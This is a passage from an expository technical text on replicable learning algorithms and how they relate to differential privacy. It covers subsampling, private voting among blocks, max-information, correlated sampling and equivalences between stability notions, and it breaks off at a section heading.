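Batching helps because the comparisons within a batch depend only on the seed and the remaining options. Rounding then makes it likely that both runs eliminate the same options at the end of the batch. With 200 pairs, the margin of error for the top figure is about 0.06, so the true rate could be slightly below the target of 0.75. The runs also drew their outcomes from a stored set of 30 judgements per pair of summaries for each article, so the test measures agreement on that fixed set, not on fresh judgements from the model.

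These experiments used far less data than the theory requires, because Deb and colleagues tuned the algorithms' error margins on separate problems instead of taking them from the proofs. In the simulations, all runs of the replicable algorithms settled on the best option within 6 million rounds. With the theorem's error margins, the better of the two algorithms would have needed more than a billion comparisons for each option before it could eliminate any, and the whole experiment lasted only 250 million rounds. The tuned versions have no proven value of ρ, so their measured agreement may not carry over to very different problems.

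*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) reports a similar gap between theory and practice. In one experiment, a program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart from recorded data, and rounded its learned weights to a grid of width 0.2. Over 100 runs, each on a random part of the recordings, a fraction of the data was enough for runs to produce identical weights. The theoretical bound on the data needed by the most similar algorithm grows with the 23rd power of the number of steps and the 8th power of the inverse error. For five steps and an error of 0.1, these factors alone give about 10²⁴. However, random parts of one dataset overlap, which makes agreement easier than with independent samples.

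A second experiment in the same paper trained neural networks on two Atari games, with 15 runs for each version, and rounded the networks' estimates of how good each action was. It measured how often networks trained with different seeds chose the same action, a looser requirement than ρ-replicability. Rounding increased agreement in both games. But in Breakout, networks with rounding alone often chose the same poor actions and scored badly. Adding a penalty on large weights restored scores to about the level of the ordinary networks and kept the higher agreement.

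## How does a replicable algorithm become a differentially private one?

Most samples lead a replicable algorithm to the same output, so a single person's record rarely matters. Differential privacy also limits how much one record can matter, but the two guarantees differ in four ways:

| | Differential privacy | Replicability |
|---|---|---|
| What changes between two runs | One record | The whole sample |
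| Which data the guarantee covers | Every dataset | Typical samples from a distribution |
| What stays the same | The probability of each output, roughly | The output itself |
| The algorithm's random bits | Secret | Shared, and possibly public |

A privacy guarantee for one record does not extend to a whole new sample. By a standard lemma that Bun and colleagues use, changing k records replaces ε by kε and δ by δ·(e^(kε)−1)/(e^ε−1). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the new δ reaches 1 at 116 records, so the guarantee is empty for a second survey of 40,000 people, which replaces every record.

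When the data are typical, replicability nearly guarantees that changing one record won't change the output. Let S be a sample from D, let S′ be S with one record redrawn from D, and let T be a separate sample from D. S and S′ are each independent of T, so with a shared seed, each gives a different output from T with probability at most ρ. S and S′ therefore give different outputs with probability at most 2ρ.

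This argument fails for unusual datasets. For example, the algorithm described earlier returns 1 for one special sequence of answers, the first half yes and the second half no, and 0 for everything else. Two runs on n records disagree with probability at most 2^(1−n), but changing one record of the special sequence always changes the output. A method that turns replicable algorithms into private ones must protect datasets like this one too.

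### Running on a random subsample

In their 2021 workshop paper, Impagliazzo and colleagues solved this problem by treating the dataset as a distribution. Suppose a replicable algorithm A needs n records and the dataset S has m records. The new algorithm picks n records from S at random, allowing repeats, and runs A on them with a fresh seed.

These n records are drawn independently from the distribution that gives each record in S probability 1/m. Since A is replicable on every distribution, it is replicable on this one, however unusual S is. For example, if S is the special sequence, the random picks scramble its order, and the subsample is special with probability only 2^(−n).

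The proof of privacy compares S with a neighbouring dataset S′, which has x′ in place of the record x:

1. Draw two subsamples U and W from S, and run A on both with the same seed. The outputs differ with probability at most ρ.
2. W misses x with probability at least 1 − n/m. Given that it does, the outputs differ with probability at most ρ/(1 − n/m) = ρm/(m−n).
3. The same bound holds for a subsample U′ of S′ and a W that misses x′.
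4. A subsample that misses the changed record contains only records that S and S′ share, so it has the same distribution in both cases. We can therefore compare U and U′ with the same W. Their outputs differ with probability at most 2ρm/(m−n).

If m is more than 2n, this probability is below 4ρ. Replacing x with x′ then changes the probability of any set of outputs by less than 4ρ, so the new algorithm is (0, 4ρ)-differentially private.

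Subsampling gives some privacy even without replicability. The subsample contains the changed record with probability at most n/m, so any algorithm that runs on it is (0, n/m)-differentially private. With m = 25n records, δ = 0.04. For tasks like the coin problem, collecting 25 times as much data would require less data than making the algorithm 0.01-replicable, which multiplies the data by a factor on the order of 1/ρ², or 10,000.

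The theorem also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A subsample with repeated records is not an independent sample from D, even if S is, so A may be less accurate on it. The average number of repeated pairs is about n²/(2m), or n/4 when m = 2n. Repeats are unlikely only when m is much larger than n².

### Why a δ of 4ρ is too weak

Suppose an algorithm prints k records chosen at random from a dataset of m. It is (0, k/m)-differentially private, because changing one record affects the output only if that record is printed, which happens with probability k/m. With 40,000 people, an algorithm with δ = 0.04 could therefore publish the full records of 1,600 of them. Even δ = 1/m allows it to publish one person's record, so δ should be far below 1/m.

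Reaching a δ of 10⁻⁶ by lowering ρ requires ρ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Since the data grow as 1/ρ², this takes 1.6 billion times as much data as ρ = 0.01. The larger dataset also lowers the target for δ. If m is of order 1/ρ², then 1/m is of order ρ², which is far smaller than 4ρ when ρ is small.

A better proof could not remove this difficulty, because an algorithm with ε = 0 and a very small δ is useless. Suppose all m people in a dataset answer no, and their answers are changed to yes one at a time. Each change alters the probability of any output by at most δ, so all m changes alter it by at most mδ. If δ is 0.001/m, the algorithm behaves almost identically whether everyone answers no or everyone answers yes. A useful algorithm with such a small δ needs a positive ε, which lets each change multiply the probabilities by a small factor.

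### Voting on the output

Bun and colleagues reach a small δ by adapting a construction from Ghazi and colleagues. In its simplest form, the private algorithm does the following:

1. Split the dataset into k separate blocks of n records.
2. Draw one seed, and run the replicable algorithm A on every block with that seed.
3. Treat the k outputs as votes, and use a differentially private method to select the most common one.

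Each record is in only one block, so changing it changes at most one vote. If the selection method is differentially private with respect to a change in one vote, the whole algorithm is differentially private. This holds for every dataset and seed, even if A is not replicable. The seed can therefore be public, and only the selection noise has to stay secret.

Replicability makes the result accurate. A 0.01-replicable algorithm is also (0.1, 0.1)-replicable, so at least 90 per cent of seeds have a canonical output that each block returns with probability at least 0.9. That output wins by a wide margin, so a little noise in the selection rarely changes the result. On an unusual dataset the votes may be scattered and the result poor, but it is still private. For example, if all 40 blocks contain the special sequence, changing one record lowers the votes for the output 1 only from 40 to 39.

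The selection has to be random because one vote can decide a close election. One simple method works as follows:

1. Count the votes for each output that received at least one.
2. Add independent Laplace noise with average size 2/ε to each count.
3. Discard every output whose noisy count is below 1 + (2/ε) · ln(1/(2δ)).
4. Return the remaining output with the highest noisy count, or no answer if none remains.

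Changing a vote lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. Because of the noise, each of these changes alters the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so together they alter it by at most e^ε. The exception is an output with a single vote, which may have no votes on the neighbouring dataset and so could never win there. Such an output passes the cut-off only if its noise is at least (2/ε) · ln(1/(2δ)), which has probability δ.

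### How many blocks the vote needs

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise has an average size of 2 and the cut-off is about 27.2 votes. Suppose the seed is good and each block returns the canonical output with probability 0.9. With 40 blocks, the canonical output gets 36 votes on average, and the selection fails to return it about 1 per cent of the time. With 50 blocks, it fails about once in 7,500 runs. Here ln(1/δ)/ε is 13.8, so 40 blocks is about three times that value.

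To keep the failure rate at 1 per cent with δ = 10⁻¹², the vote needs about 72 blocks. Making δ a million times smaller therefore takes less than twice as much data. With the subsampling method, the same reduction would require a ρ a million times smaller, and so about a trillion times as much data. Reducing ε to 0.1 raises the number of blocks the vote needs to about 380.

The vote uses far more data than simple tasks require. The cut-off survey needs about 4,100 people to be (0.1, 0.1)-replicable, so 40 blocks need 164,000. A pollster could instead ask 150 people, add Laplace noise of average size 1 to the number of yes answers, and check whether the result is above 75. This method is also private with ε = 1, and it gives an acceptable answer about 99 per cent of the time. But the vote works for any statistical task that has a replicable algorithm. It is also fast whenever that algorithm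 is fast, because it only runs the algorithm many times and counts the outputs.

### Trying several seeds

The vote can fail because of an unlucky seed. In the cut-off survey, a seed may set the cut-off equal to the true share. About 20 of the 40 blocks then return "yes" and the rest "no", so both counts are usually below 27.2 and the algorithm gives no answer. Adding blocks would not make either answer more popular than the other, but drawing another seed would probably help.

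If a tenth of seeds are bad, two independent seeds are both bad 1 per cent of the time. In general, a failure probability of β requires on the order of log(1/β) seeds. Bun and colleagues give each seed its own blocks, so a record still affects only one vote, and then hold a single election among all the outputs. Their private algorithm needs a sample of order

n · (log(1/δ) · log(1/β)/ε + log²(1/β)).

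Each of the log(1/β) seeds needs about log(1/δ)/ε blocks to overcome the noise, plus another log(1/β) blocks so that a good seed's canonical output almost certainly gets its share of the votes. When δ is much smaller than β, the first term dominates.

Holding one election for all seeds increases the failure probability to order β · log(1/β). Suppose A gives a wrong output 1 per cent of the time, and the private algorithm runs A on 40 blocks for each of two seeds. These 80 runs produce 0.8 wrong outputs on average, so by Markov's inequality they produce 20 or more with probability at most 4 per cent. A wrong output that gets many votes could win. With more seeds there are more runs, so a wrong output has more chances to collect enough votes.

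Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, reduced the failure probability to 5β by holding a separate election for each seed. An election returns its winner only if the noisy top count exceeds 70 per cent of the votes. The algorithm then picks one of the returned outputs at random. Changing one record affects only one election, so the extra elections do not weaken the privacy guarantee.

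The bound of 5β comes from splitting the seeds by how often A is wrong on them. As in amplification, A can be wrong more than half the time on at most a 2β share of seeds. On any other seed, wrong outputs rarely get 60 per cent of the votes, so the election almost never returns one. Overall, each election returns a wrong output with probability at most 2.2β and an acceptable one with probability at least 0.49. A returned output is therefore wrong with probability at most 2.2β/0.49, or about 4.5β. The chance that no election returns anything adds at most β/10. The algorithm needs somewhat more data when ε is small, because the log²(1/β) term is now also divided by ε.

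Blanc and colleagues needed this conversion to show that other reasonable definitions of privacy lead back to differential privacy. They consider any measure of privacy that meets four conditions:

- Reordering the records or relabelling their values does not weaken privacy.
- A private algorithm cannot reveal nearly the whole dataset.
- Running several algorithms on the same data weakens privacy more slowly than in proportion to their number.
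- Using k times as much data can make privacy about k times stronger.

They prove that any algorithm that is private by such a measure has a differentially private counterpart that solves the same tasks with polynomially more data. The proof builds an algorithm whose output distributions on two samples are close on average, then makes it replicable. Finally, it runs the replicable algorithm on many separate samples with shared random seeds and privately selects an output that many runs agree on.

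### Privacy without δ

The selection method uses δ to cover the case where an output has one vote on one dataset and none on its neighbour. *Pure* differential privacy does not allow this because it requires δ = 0. Any output that is possible on one dataset must then be possible on every dataset, including those where it gets no votes.

A standard method for pure privacy, the exponential mechanism, returns each possible output with probability proportional to e^(ε·v/2), where v is its number of votes. Any one output with no votes is very unlikely to be chosen, but there may be an enormous number of them, so the number of blocks has to grow with the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. With ε = 1 and 2^100 possible outputs, the vote needs about 170 blocks for a 1 per cent failure rate, compared with 40 when δ is 10⁻⁶. Blanc and colleagues also study Rényi differential privacy, which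 limits an average of the probability ratios instead of the largest one. There the number of blocks grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, and they show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

Pure privacy can also limit how efficiently an algorithm reduces its failure probability. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* shows this for *parities*, rules that label a string of d bits by whether the sum of certain chosen bits is odd. Its replicable learner runs in polynomial time and needs a sample of order

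(d⁶/(ρ²α²)) · log(1/ρ) + log(1/β)/α.

The failure probability β appears only in the second term, which does not depend on d. An earlier result by Georgiev and Hopkins shows that the data requirement of purely private polynomial-time learners must grow faster than log(1/β)/(εα), unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If they cannot, no general polynomial-time method can turn replicable algorithms into purely private ones while preserving how their data requirement depends on β.

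### Users with many records

*User-level* privacy protects all of one person's records at once. One approach is to limit each person's contribution. For data divided into partitions, *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a method that keeps a user's data in a fixed number of randomly chosen partitions and drops the rest. Each user can then affect only that many counts, and the method scales the Laplace noise to that number.

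Ghazi and colleagues use the vote instead and treat each user's records as one block, so a user with 10,000 records gets the same protection as a user with one.

The number of users needed is of order log(1/(δβ))/ε, however complicated the class of rules is. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, by the earlier calculation, 40 users with a good seed are enough to select the canonical rule 99 per cent of the time. A more complicated class does require more records from each user. That number is polynomial in 1/α and in the class's Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that sees examples one at a time.

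Ghazi and colleagues also prove that the number of users cannot be much smaller. For sufficiently complex classes, any user-level private learner needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε users, even if each user has unlimited records. An earlier paper had conjectured, in a somewhat different setting, that learning with so few users was impossible.

The shared seed is essential to this result. An earlier learner by Bun, Livni and Moran, which does not share a seed, returns one particular rule with a probability that can shrink exponentially with the Littlestone dimension d. If that probability were 2^(−20), it would take about a million users to make even one vote for the rule likely.

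The algorithm that protects single records tries several seeds, but Ghazi and colleagues use only one. Trying several would mean either dividing the users among the seeds, which requires more users, or letting each user vote several times, which requires more noise. Instead, they make the learner so replicable that a single seed is bad with probability at most β/3. This requires more records per user, which is acceptable if users have plenty.

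The running time of their general learner grows at least exponentially in the Littlestone dimension. For a learner that uses only statistical queries, they give a fast version in which users agree on each answer before moving to the next query. If the original learner is efficient, so is the private one, and the number of users is still of order log(1/δ)/ε.

In the *local* model, each user adds noise before sending anything, so the messages themselves are private, even from whoever collects the votes. To learn parities on d bits in this model, Ghazi and colleagues need on the order of d/ε² users, each with on the order of d³ examples. With one example per user, the number of users has to grow exponentially with d.

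Hopkins and Moran's private algorithm, which uses few random bits, takes the same kind of block vote, so it also protects a user who supplies a whole block. Bun and colleagues extended user-level privacy beyond classification to every statistical task with finitely many possible outputs, a problem Ghazi and colleagues had left open. Bun and colleagues start from an algorithm that protects single records, make it replicable with the reverse conversion, and then give each user one vote. If the original algorithm needed n records, each user needs a number of records that grows nearly as n².

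## How does a differentially private algorithm become a replicable one?

Sharing a seed is not enough to make a private algorithm replicable. The two survey teams added the same Laplace noise to their counts of 19,948 and 20,048, and the results still differed by 100.

How often the teams can agree also depends on the amount of noise. Two Laplace distributions with the same ε and centres g apart are at total variation distance 1 − e^(−εg/2). At ε = 0.1 the distance between the teams' output distributions is 0.993, so two runs agree at most 0.7 per cent of the time, however they use their random bits. At ε = 0.0005 the average noise is 2,000 instead of 10, and the distance is only 0.025, so the teams could nearly always publish the same number if they had a way to pick it together.

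Bun and colleagues solve both problems for any private algorithm with finitely many possible outputs. Their conversion has four steps:

1. Run the private algorithm on a random part of a larger dataset, which makes its privacy guarantee much stronger.
2. Use the stronger guarantee to limit how closely the output can be tied to the particular sample.
3. Deduce that, for most samples, the output distribution is close to one that depends only on the data source.
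4. Use the shared seed to draw from these similar distributions in a way that usually gives both runs the same output.

### Stronger privacy from a subsample

Let A be an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm that needs n records. The new algorithm takes m records, picks n of them at random without repeats, and runs A on those. Changing one record matters only if the algorithm picks it, which has probability n/m. The new algorithm is therefore (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private with

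ε₁ = (n/m) · (e^ε − 1) and δ₁ = (n/m) · δ.

For n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and m = 1 million, ε₁ is about 0.0001, or 0.1/√m.

The new algorithm is as accurate as A. Picking n records without repeats from an independent sample gives another independent sample, so A fails no more often than before. The subsampling method for turning replicable algorithms into private ones allows repeats and lacks this guarantee.

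### Max-information

A second team replaces all m records, and the privacy guarantee for groups is useless for that many changes, even after subsampling. The product m · ε₁ is at least nε, however large m is. In the example it is above 100, so the probability of an output could change by a factor of e^100.

When records are independent, the effects of replacing them partly cancel. If half the population would answer yes, redrawing a survey of 40,000 people changes the number of yes answers by only about 113 on average, even though every answer can be replaced. Each record can raise or lower the logarithm of an output's probability by at most ε₁. If these changes are random, their sum over m records is of order ε₁√m, as in a random walk. This is about nε/√m, which shrinks as m grows.

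*Max-information* makes this idea precise. Let S and S′ be independent samples from the same source. An algorithm has max-information at most k, with slack γ, if for every set O of sample–output pairs

Pr[(S, A(S)) ∈ O] ≤ 2^k · Pr[(S, A(S′)) ∈ O] + γ.

The left side pairs a sample with the output computed from it, and the right side pairs it with the output computed from an unrelated sample. An algorithm that ignores its data has k = 0. An algorithm that returns its whole sample of m fair coin flips has k close to m, because its output always equals the sample it was given but equals an unrelated sample with probability 2^(−m).

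Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, bounded the max-information of private algorithms. In the form that Bun and colleagues use, the bound says that for any t > 0,

k ≤ C · m · (ε₁² + √(δ₁/ε₁)) + 6tε₁√m, with γ = e^(−t²/2) + c · m · √(δ₁/ε₁),

where c and C are constants. The term 6tε₁√m corresponds to the random walk, and the term in mε₁² to a slow drift. When δ₁ is positive, the bound depends on the records being independent. Pure differential privacy limits max-information even for dependent records.

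Bun and colleagues set ε₁ = ρ/√(8m · ln(1/ρ)) and require δ₁ to be at most ε₁ρ⁶/m². With t = √(8 ln(1/ρ)), the random-walk term is exactly 6ρ, so k is of order ρ and γ of order ρ³. For m = 1 million and ρ = 0.1, δ₁ can be at most about 2 × 10⁻²³. Even a value this small is practical, because the amount of data that most private algorithms need grows only with log(1/δ).

### Perfect generalization

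Write P_S for the distribution of the algorithm's output on a fixed sample S, over its own random bits. The algorithm is *(β′, ε′, δ′)-one-way perfectly generalizing* if every data distribution D has a reference distribution Q_D such that, with probability at least 1−β′ over S, every set O of outputs satisfies

P_S(O) ≤ e^(ε′) · Q_D(O) + δ′.

Cummings, Ligett and colleagues introduced the two-way version in 2016. It also requires Q_D(O) ≤ e^(ε′) · P_S(O) + δ′, though their definition places δ′ slightly differently. In both versions, anyone who knows D could produce nearly the same outputs without seeing the sample.

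Suppose the noisy count adds noise of average size 2,000, a share p of the population would say yes, and Q_D is the Laplace distribution centred on 40,000p with the same spread. The count before noise falls within 200 of that centre on more than 95 per cent of samples. On those samples, the probability of any outcome is within a factor of e^(0.0005 × 200) = e^0.1 of its probability under Q_D, so the noisy count is (0.05, 0.1, 0)-perfectly generalizing.

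For a general algorithm with max-information k and slack γ, Bun and colleagues let Q_D be the distribution of the output on a fresh sample. Call an output *bad* for S if it is at least 2^(2k) times as likely under P_S as under Q_D. Let q be the probability that A(S) is bad for S, and let q′ be the probability that the output A(S′) from an unrelated sample is bad for S. The proof has three parts:

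- The definition of max-information gives q ≤ 2^k · q′ + γ.
- The definition of a bad output gives q′ ≤ 2^(−2k) · q.
- Together these give q ≤ γ/(1 − 2^(−k)).

Let β̂ be the square root of this last bound. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a bad output exceeds β̂ for at most a β̂ fraction of samples, so the algorithm is (β̂, 2k, β̂)-one-way perfectly generalizing. When k is about ρ, the denominator 1 − 2^(−k) is about 0.7ρ, so γ must be of order ρ³ for β̂ to be of order ρ.

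One-way closeness implies closeness in total variation distance. For ε′ ≤ 1, e^(ε′) is at most 1 + 2ε′, so P_S(O) exceeds Q_D(O) by at most 2ε′ + δ′. Applying the same inequality to the outputs outside O shows that P_S(O) is also at most 2ε′ + δ′ below Q_D(O). The total variation distance between P_S and Q_D is therefore at most 2ε′ + δ′ for most samples.

### Correlated sampling

Two runs now have similar output distributions, but each run has access only to its own. *Correlated sampling* uses a random string r to draw from a distribution P. Over the random choice of r, it returns each item with exactly its probability under P. If two runs use the same r with distributions at distance d, they return different items with probability at most 2d/(1+d), however many items there are.

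In the standard method, the seed supplies a list of pairs, each made up of a random item and a random number between 0 and 1. Each run goes through the list in order and returns the first item whose paired number is below the probability that its own distribution gives that item. Items with higher probability are proportionally more likely to be returned, so the run draws from the right distribution.

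Suppose one run has the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) over three items and the other has (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so the total variation distance between them is 0.1. If the first dart lands in column 3 at height 0.82, both runs ignore it. If the next lands in column 2 at height 0.25, both return item 2. If it lands at height 0.35 instead, only the second run accepts it, and the first run moves on to later darts.

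The runs agree if the first dart that hits either chart hits both. The bars overlap in an area of 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, and together they cover 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.1. The runs therefore agree with probability at least 0.9/1.1 and disagree with probability at most about 0.18. In general the two areas are 1−d and 1+d, so the probability of disagreement is at most 2d/(1+d). The exact probability in this example is about 0.12, because a run that rejects a dart may still return the same item later. Two independent draws would disagree with probability 1 − (0.5 · 0.4 + 0.3 · 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.2) = 0.64.

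Somebody who knew both distributions could pair the draws so that they differ with probability exactly d, here 0.1. The two runs' draws differ more often than that because neither run has access to the other's distribution. Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues (2016), in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling*, credit the general method to Holenstein and prove that no other method has a better guarantee in terms of d alone.

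Their proof gives each run a random set of items, which includes each item independently with probability 1−d, and asks the run to pick one item from its own set. If the sets are large, the uniform distributions over them are at distance about d. The best strategy is for both runs to go through the items in the same order and take the first one in their set. Writing p for 1−d, they choose the same item with probability at most

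Σ_i (1−p)^(2(i−1)) · p² = p/(2−p) = (1−d)/(1+d),

so they disagree with probability at least 2d/(1+d).

### Putting the steps together

The replicable algorithm computes P_S for its sample and uses the seed's darts to draw an output from it. P_S has to include the random choice of subsample as well as the private algorithm's noise, so the replicable algorithm averages the output probabilities over every possible subsample. Using the darts on a single subsample would fail, because two small subsamples can have very different output distributions. On each sample, the replicable algorithm's output has the same distribution as the private algorithm's, so it is equally accurate. Computing P_S and throwing enough darts can take exponential time.

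To bound the disagreement, imagine a third run that throws the same darts at Q_D. With probability at least 1−2β′, both real runs have distributions within 2ε′ + δ′ of Q_D. Each of them then differs from the imaginary run with probability at most 2(2ε′ + δ′). Adding everything up, two runs disagree with probability at most

4(β′ + 2ε′ + δ′).

If all three parameters are 0.005, this is 8 per cent. All three are of order ρ in the construction, so the resulting algorithm is replicable with disagreement probability of order ρ.

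The bound can be very loose. For the noisy count with average noise 2,000, it is 4(0.05 + 0.2) = 1, which guarantees nothing. Computing the distance between the output distributions directly gives a much better bound. Two counts differ by at most 113 on average, so the output distributions are at an average distance of at most 0.028, and correlated sampling makes the runs disagree at most 5.5 per cent of the time. The teams can round their noisy counts to whole numbers between 0 and 40,000 to have finitely many outputs, and this is safe because rounding never moves two distributions further apart.

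### Why the data requirement grows quadratically

The conversion works when nε/√m, the typical effect of redrawing the sample, is about ρ. Solving for m gives

m ≈ (nε/ρ)²,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. An algorithm with n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 needs about a million records for ρ = 0.1, and one that needs twice as many records to begin with needs four million.

The sample size is squared because the conversion treats the private algorithm as a black box. Subsampling strengthens privacy in proportion to m, but the sampling noise between two datasets grows as √m, so the net gain is only √m. An algorithm that can reach ε ≈ ρ/√m with less data avoids the squaring. The noisy count can do this because its error is the noise divided by the number of people. Setting ε to ρ/√m directly adds an average error of 1/(ρ√m) to the share, which is within a tolerance τ when m is about 1/(τρ)². For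 τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, that is 40,000 people. The 1/(τρ)² growth matches the rate that Impagliazzo and colleagues proved unavoidable for the coin problem. The black-box conversion, starting from a private count of 400 people with ε = 1, needs more than 16 million.

For some other problems, Bun and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a nearly quadratic increase.

### Infinitely many outputs

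The standard method needs a finite list of outputs because each dart picks a column uniformly at random, and no uniform choice exists among infinitely many columns. Banihashem and colleagues consider this a mild restriction, because most algorithms can round their answers. For example, a survey can report multiples of 0.001, which leaves 1,001 possible answers. Rounding is harder for classifiers, because moving a cut-off on the real line to the nearest grid point can ruin its accuracy if all the data lie between two grid points.

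Kalavasis, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms*, extended the dart method to many infinite output spaces. They start from *total variation indistinguishability*. An algorithm is ρ-TV indistinguishable if, for every data distribution, the expected total variation distance between its output distributions P_S and P_S′ on two independent samples is at most ρ. Every ρ-replicable algorithm has this property, because the distance is the smallest probability of disagreement over all ways of pairing the two outputs, and sharing a seed is one such way.

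A one-way perfectly generalizing algorithm also has this property, with ρ = 2β′ + 4ε′ + 2δ′. An older notion called TV stability is much weaker, because it applies only to neighbouring datasets. Any learner satisfies it when run on a small random part of the data.

In the other direction, Kalavasis and colleagues turn a ρ-TV indistinguishable algorithm into a 2ρ/(1+ρ)-replicable one by changing how it uses its random bits, while keeping the same output distribution on every sample. For example, a program can add Laplace noise z to a count, or it can draw random points until one falls under the Laplace curve centered at that count. Both methods give the same output distribution, but when the noise is large, only the second makes two runs with the same seed likely to agree.

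The method fixes one reference distribution over outputs in advance, and this distribution must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability on some sample. Each dart's column is a random draw from the reference distribution. The bars become a curve f(h), which measures how many times as likely the output h is under P_S as under the reference.

The curve may have no upper bound, so no finite board can cover it. The seed therefore supplies an infinite random collection of darts, each with a time, called a Poisson point process. Each run selects the earliest dart that lands under its curve.

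A suitable reference always exists if there are countably many possible records, such as all finite strings of text. We can then list the possible samples as S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, and the reference can mix the algorithm's output distributions on these samples with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This mixture depends on the algorithm but not on the data, so two runs can share it.

Some uncountable output spaces also have a reference. The estimates in *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) are real numbers with Gaussian noise, and their distributions all have densities on the same space. That is enough for the Poisson darts to work, although the running time grows exponentially with the number of situations and actions. For classifiers, Hopkins and colleagues first draw a large finite sample of examples, which leaves finitely many labellings to choose from. This suits their looser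 requirement of approximate replicability, where two runs may return slightly different rules.

Nobody has found a conversion that works for all output spaces. Bun and colleagues suggest that a list version of the heavy-hitters problem may separate perfect generalization from replicability when there are infinitely many outputs.

### A route through the Littlestone dimension

For classification, Kalavasis and colleagues give a second conversion that works for any set of examples, countable or not. It uses only the fact that a private learner exists, which implies, by a theorem of Alon, Livni and colleagues, that the class has finite Littlestone dimension. Every such class has a learner that returns one particular rule with positive probability. The replicable learner runs that learner many times, uses the heavy-hitters algorithm to list the rules that come up often, and replicably picks an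 accurate one from this short list.

The proof can start from a very weak private learner. At suitable privacy parameters, the learner only needs to achieve an error slightly below 1/2 slightly more than half the time. But the proof never runs this learner, so it does not turn existing private software into replicable software. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* notes that this route, in its general form, may not be computable.

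The new learner also needs an enormous sample. Its size is polynomial in the Littlestone dimension, which may be an exponential tower in the private learner's sample size n. A tower of five 2s, 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), already has 19,729 digits. The conversion by Bun and colleagues needs only roughly n² records and works for every statistical task with finitely many outputs.

### From replicability back to perfect generalization

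Any ρ-replicable algorithm is perfectly generalizing with ε′ = 0 and with β′ and δ′ of order ρ. Many applications need much smaller β′ and δ′, often below 1/n. Reducing ρ to that level multiplies the data needed by about 1/δ′², which is a trillion when δ′ = 10⁻⁶.

Bun and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by allowing a positive ε′. Their algorithm draws on the order of log(1/δ′) seeds, so that at least one is almost certainly good. For each seed, it runs the replicable algorithm on t fresh samples and records the most common output and how often it appeared. It then uses the exponential mechanism to choose one of the recorded outputs.

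Several seeds may be good, each with its own canonical output, and it is hard to make two runs choose the same one. Perfect generalization requires only that both runs choose each output with similar probability, which a smooth random choice ensures.

Each vote must count for less here than in the private vote, where one person can change one vote. Here every record may change, which moves the number of votes for a seed by about √t, so the mechanism divides the vote counts by a number of order √t. A good seed gets most of its t votes, so it still wins clearly if t is larger than about 1/ε′². The conversion multiplies the amount of data needed by order 1/ε′², apart from logarithmic factors in 1/ε′ and 1/δ′.

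Converting a private algorithm to a replicable one and back can reduce its δ. The second step takes a private vote among the replicable algorithm's outputs, with a much smaller δ. Apart from the quadratic increase in data from the first conversion, the amount of data needed grows only with log(1/δ). Bun, Livni and Moran had shown that such an improvement was possible for classification, but had not found an explicit method.

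Banihashem and colleagues use the same tools to solve many problems on one sample. If each of k problems has a replicable algorithm that needs n records, running all k and making each more replicable takes about nk² records. Converting through differential privacy takes about n²k, and their method takes about nk. With n = 1,000 and k = 20, the three approaches need 400,000, 20 million and 20,000 records, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on ρ.

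The first step is to make each of the k algorithms perfectly generalizing with ε′ = ρ/√k. When they run on the same data, their deviations partly cancel, so the combined ε′ grows as √k rather than k and stays near ρ. Correlated sampling then draws all k answers at once, which requires knowing every problem in advance. If each problem may depend on earlier answers, the procedure needs on the order of nk² samples.

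Correlated sampling is also useful in private algorithms. The sampler in *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable* (2026) shuffles its dataset, splits it into blocks, and privately selects the blocks' most common result, so it is private for the same reason as the block vote.

### Other equivalent notions of stability

Many other definitions of stability lead to the same learnable classes. Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023), in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, call two definitions *weakly equivalent* if the same classes of classifiers have stable learners under both. The two learners for a class may be different, and one may need far more data.

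Their definitions all compare P_S with a reference distribution, and they divide them by whether the reference may depend on the data source D. If it may, earlier results make these properties weakly equivalent:

| Possible examples | Equivalent properties |
|---|---|
| Any set | Approximate differential privacy, global stability, limits on the average log-ratio between P_S and the reference |
| Countable set | Also replicability and closeness in total variation distance |
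| Finite set | Also one-way perfect generalization and bounded max-information |

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that replicability and approximate differential privacy are equivalent for any set of examples, so that pair does not need the restriction in the second row. For global stability, any fixed positive value counts here.

Moran and colleagues add a second group of equivalent definitions, which corresponds to pure differential privacy and in which one reference must work for every data source. The group includes a pure form of perfect generalization, with no δ′, and limits on several averages of the probability ratio. In these definitions the deviation may grow with the sample size m, but more slowly than m.

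For every class that a purely private algorithm can learn, some fixed reference distribution over rules assigns total probability at least 1/q(m) to the rules that fit any given sample of m examples, where q is a polynomial. A simple learner draws rules from this distribution until one fits its whole sample. Keeping only the rules that fit raises the probability of any rule by a factor of at most q(m), and the logarithm of this factor grows only as log m, well within the limit.

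## Is replicability as easy to compute as privacy?

An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, such as the number of bits in each record. The block vote, which turns a replicable algorithm into a private one, preserves efficiency. Running a private algorithm on a random subsample, a step in the reverse conversion, is also fast. Only one of the steps that Bun and colleagues use to connect the notions of stability can take exponential time. That step is correlated sampling, which lets two runs with the same seed draw the same item from similar distributions.

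If outputs are 100-bit strings, the standard method has to try 2^100, or about 10^30, random strings on average before it accepts one. It also has to compute the probability that the private algorithm outputs each string it tries, which can be hard even when running the algorithm is easy.

### A task that is easy privately and hard replicably

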